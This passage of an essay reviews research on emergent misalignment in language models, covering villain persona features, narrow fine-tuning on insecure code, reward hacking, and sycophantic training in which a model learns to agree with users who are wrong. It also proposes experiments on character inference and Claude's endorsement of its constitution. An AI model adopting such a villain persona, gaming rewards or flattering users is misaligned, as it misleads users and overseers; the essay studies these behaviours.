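Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a page of villainous text, so training probably strengthened a villain persona that was already in the model. Work by other teams supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They searched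 a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant pattern in a model before any narrow training and showed that it affected behaviour, while a random pattern of the same size did not.

### Other explanations

According to the character explanation, the effects of training examples spread because of what the examples imply about the Assistant. But *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that identical examples of insecure code had opposite effects on Qwen2.5 models depending on the training method. Training only a small add-on to the network moved the model towards the villain, while training the whole network moved it slightly away. The researchers' explanation is that a small add-on has too little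 room to learn to write insecure code separately, so the easiest way to fit the examples is to strengthen an existing villain, whereas training the whole network leaves enough room to learn the insecure coding alone. Both methods used the same evidence about the Assistant, so that evidence can't be the whole explanation.

A related view explains the breadth of the change without supposing that the model infers what kind of character would write such code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that training makes a model bad in general more easily than it makes it bad at one task only. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards, so some of the unevenness comes from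 the model's starting point.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether training on harmful examples damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than switching the model from one character to another. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on such examples while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires correctly in the role of many different people. If the Assistant still turned nasty, the damage would not be necessary for that change.

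*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical about the whole effect. Its researchers did produce misalignment, but small changes to the training examples made a large difference. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, much as Wang and colleagues had reversed it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. But the researchers traced most of their own quick reversal to a difference in the length of the answers. After correcting for this, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This casts doubt on how lasting either change is, though it doesn't account for the experiments in which researchers changed behaviour by altering a feature directly.

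### Inferring a character is not wanting to be one

None of these experiments shows that language models care about their self-image. A model may write cruel answers because they fit the character, without preferring them for what they imply about the model. The fine-tuned models carry on in the same style, but a person who protected their self-image would probably do the opposite if they found that they had written insecure code. They might look for an excuse, avoid thinking about it, or be especially helpful next time.

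Models can describe the change in themselves. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites a finding that misaligned models' ratings of their own character track how misaligned they are. But describing a character doesn't require wanting to be like it, as when an actor describes the villain they are playing.

An experiment could separate the two by varying how much evidence a model already has about its character. Researchers could show one group of models a mixed record of their own past choices and another group a record of almost unbroken generosity, then offer each model a small advantage at a user's expense. If a model only infers its character, the generous record should make it less likely to take the advantage. If it chooses acts for the evidence they give about its character, the generous record should make it more likely to take the advantage,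 because one selfish act would hardly change the conclusion, as with the boat passenger who was already sure of being generous.

Even if the model relaxed, it might only be copying a pattern from human text, in which people with a good record allow themselves small lapses. Researchers should also ask the model to predict what a stranger with the same record would do. If its own choices matched those predictions, copying would be enough to explain them. The experiment would also miss a motive of the kind Byrnes proposes, in which the thought "me, cheating a user" is unpleasant however good one's record is. To detect that motive, researchers would have to identify such a thought inside the network and test whether suppressing it made the model cheat more.

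### Would Claude endorse its own values?

Anthropic tries to shape the Assistant's character directly, with a long document that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith hope that Claude will find on reflection that it endorses the values they describe. The first section called this property reflective stability. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that the document gives reasons for its guidance because this seems more likely to produce good values, and admits that Claude may not always live up to the document.

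Asking Claude whether it agrees would be a weak test, because training on the document should make Claude more likely to say yes, regardless of what reflection adds. Several Claude models contributed to the text, but their approval is weak evidence for the same reason if earlier training had already taught them similar values. Parfit's nobleman and his older self would likewise each have endorsed their own values.

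A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on versions of the document that differed on one value, then give every model the arguments for both sides and time to think. If each model kept defending the version it was trained on, its endorsement would mostly reflect its training. If the models came to agree, the arguments would seem to have influenced them, though they might just be returning to the opinion most common in human text. Researchers should also repeat the questions with cues like those Dubiński and colleagues used, because a value that Claude endorses in one setting and rejects in another isn't stable.

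### Would copied approval-seeking last?

Human text is full of people who want to be liked, feel ashamed and try to live up to their own standards, and a model that imitates people will imitate this too. The dispute is about whether more capable models would still behave this way.

Marks and colleagues give some reasons to expect that it could. They report that the Assistant draws on the same internal features as human and fictional characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines a character without replacing the underlying mechanisms. Copied conduct also continues without praise. A child's learned values fade when rewards stop, according to the learning rule in the first section, but a model's network stays the same until someone trains it again. If the copied character includes loyalty to its own ideals, a more capable model might also protect those ideals more skilfully.

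Byrnes's theory gives a reason for doubt. He thinks that real and imagined approval keep rewarding people for good conduct, whereas a language model has copied the conduct without the drive behind it. If he is right, further reinforcement learning would move the model towards whatever earned a high score. The reward hacking experiments show that this can happen, and researchers can easily turn good models bad, which suggests that little holds the copied character in place. Developers can use inoculation to limit the damage, but only from bad behaviour they have anticipated.

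Approval-seeking might also last in a worse form. Because developers reward answers that people prefer, training can make a model more inclined to seek approval and less inclined to try to deserve it. Wichers and colleagues produced a small version of this when they trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users who were wrong.

Reflection could also undo what a model has copied. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* argues that a human-shaped identity is unstable for artificial systems, and that they will increasingly have room to reflect on it. Marks and colleagues give examples of where a human identity doesn't fit. Claude has written about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. A model that reflected on this would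 have to stop claiming to wear a blazer, but it wouldn't have to give up honesty for the same reason, because honesty doesn't depend on having a body. But if it had been honest only because the people in its training text are, it might question why it should keep copying them.
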